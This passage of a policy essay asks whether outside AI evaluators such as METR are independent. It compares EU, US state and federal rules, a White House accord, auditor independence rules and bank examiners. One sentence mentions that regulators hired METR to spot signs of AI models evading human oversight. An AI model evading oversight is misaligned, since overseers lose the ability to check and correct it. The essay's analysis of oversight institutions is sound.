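Governments also want outside evaluation. In July 2026, a network that includes the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya called third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted use of advanced AI (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026)). But most of the relevant laws and codes either don't address independence or address only the evaluator's relationship to the company.

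| Text | Who chooses the evaluator? | Does it reach donors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company | No |
| EU AI Act, for experts the Commission appoints | The European Commission | Not directly; experts must declare their interests |
| California and New York laws | The company | No |
| Illinois law | The company | Donors matter less, because the company commissions the audit |
| White House accord | The company | No |

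Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception resembles the FDA's old practice of documenting a search before granting a waiver. The code also expects companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't make clear what that means in practice.

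The AI Act has stricter rules for its scientific panel, whose experts advise the EU's AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and publish a declaration of interests. Like the code, the Act defines independence by ties to companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on a grant from a foundation with Anthropic shares could qualify, though a thorough declaration would list the grant.

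Unlike any company's policy, the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and require the company to provide access, including to source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, so the experts it appoints don't need to stay on good terms with the company to see the model.

The Commission has also hired METR to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR relies on the goodwill of the companies being regulated for much of its other work. Its expertise probably justifies hiring it, but when METR gives advice, the Commission should know which of those companies METR is negotiating with.

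American state laws are weaker on independence. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It doesn't define independence, so a company could report an assessment by a close business partner. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments, follows California's law closely.

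Illinois goes further. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. But the company chooses the auditor, who will have the usual reason to please a client that could hire it again.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR still depends on company policy.

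Congress had not changed that by early December. Transformer described three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As federal employees, they would be subject to the same conflict-of-interest law as the FDA's advisers. That law wouldn't count shares held by a foundation that had funded an evaluator's previous job as a conflict.

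### What auditors' rules would add

Auditors of American listed companies face much more detailed independence rules. Many of these date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an honest but unwelcome audit could have cost Andersen both.

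The act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. They can't keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audits, because they would later have to judge their own work. A similar rule for AI could affect METR. METR says it has helped AI companies develop their safety policies, and it has reviewed reports that companies write under such policies. It takes no fee from the companies, but it might still hesitate to criticise a policy it had helped write.

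A new lead audit partner must take over after five years. If someone who worked on a client's audit at the firm becomes one of the client's top executives, the firm generally has to wait a year before it can audit the company again. The firm, the people working on the audit, and their spouses and dependants cannot own any of the client's shares. The FDA, by contrast, can grant waivers for smaller holdings.

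Auditors' rules also cover close friendships, at least in extreme cases. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed accountants' standards. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges has a point, since in 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over two partners who had become too close to clients, one through a romance and the other through a friendship. METR could deal with most such ties by choosing different reviewers, unless nearly everyone on its staff has them.

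Unlike the AI texts, the accounting rules sometimes cover a client's owners. An organisation that controls the client counts as part of the client, and an auditor generally can't borrow from a shareholder with significant influence over the client. Before 2019, the SEC set the threshold for loans at 10% of the client's shares. Under similar rules for AI evaluators, a grant from the OpenAI Foundation would count as money from OpenAI, because the foundation appoints OpenAI's board. A grant from Good Ventures would not count as money from Anthropic, because Good Ventures owns at most 0.8% of the company. But those shares may be about half of everything Good Ventures owns, and a rule based only on control would not cover the resulting conflict of interest.

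Sarbanes-Oxley also changed who hires the auditor. A committee of directors from outside management must choose the audit firm, set its fee and oversee its work. The directors still represent the shareholders, but the executives whose accounts are under review can no longer replace an auditor on their own. In Anthropic's scheme, the company decides who evaluates it, which tier each evaluator enters and whether that evaluator moves up.

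### Embedded examiners in banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. These examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away for writing a critical report. Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving government before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect, and SE Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

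Even examiners with legal authority can defer too much to the institutions they examine. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found that the New York Fed's staff were often afraid to speak up and that some were too deferential to the banks they supervised.

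Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to change that finding. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. In 2014, journalists released recordings she had secretly made of some of her meetings, in which colleagues discussed how to avoid antagonising Goldman.

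No donor funded those examiners, and Goldman could not end their access. But they worked alongside the bank's staff every day, as METR's six researchers now do at Anthropic. METR could rotate its researchers, as audit firms rotate partners, but each replacement would need time to learn Anthropic's systems.
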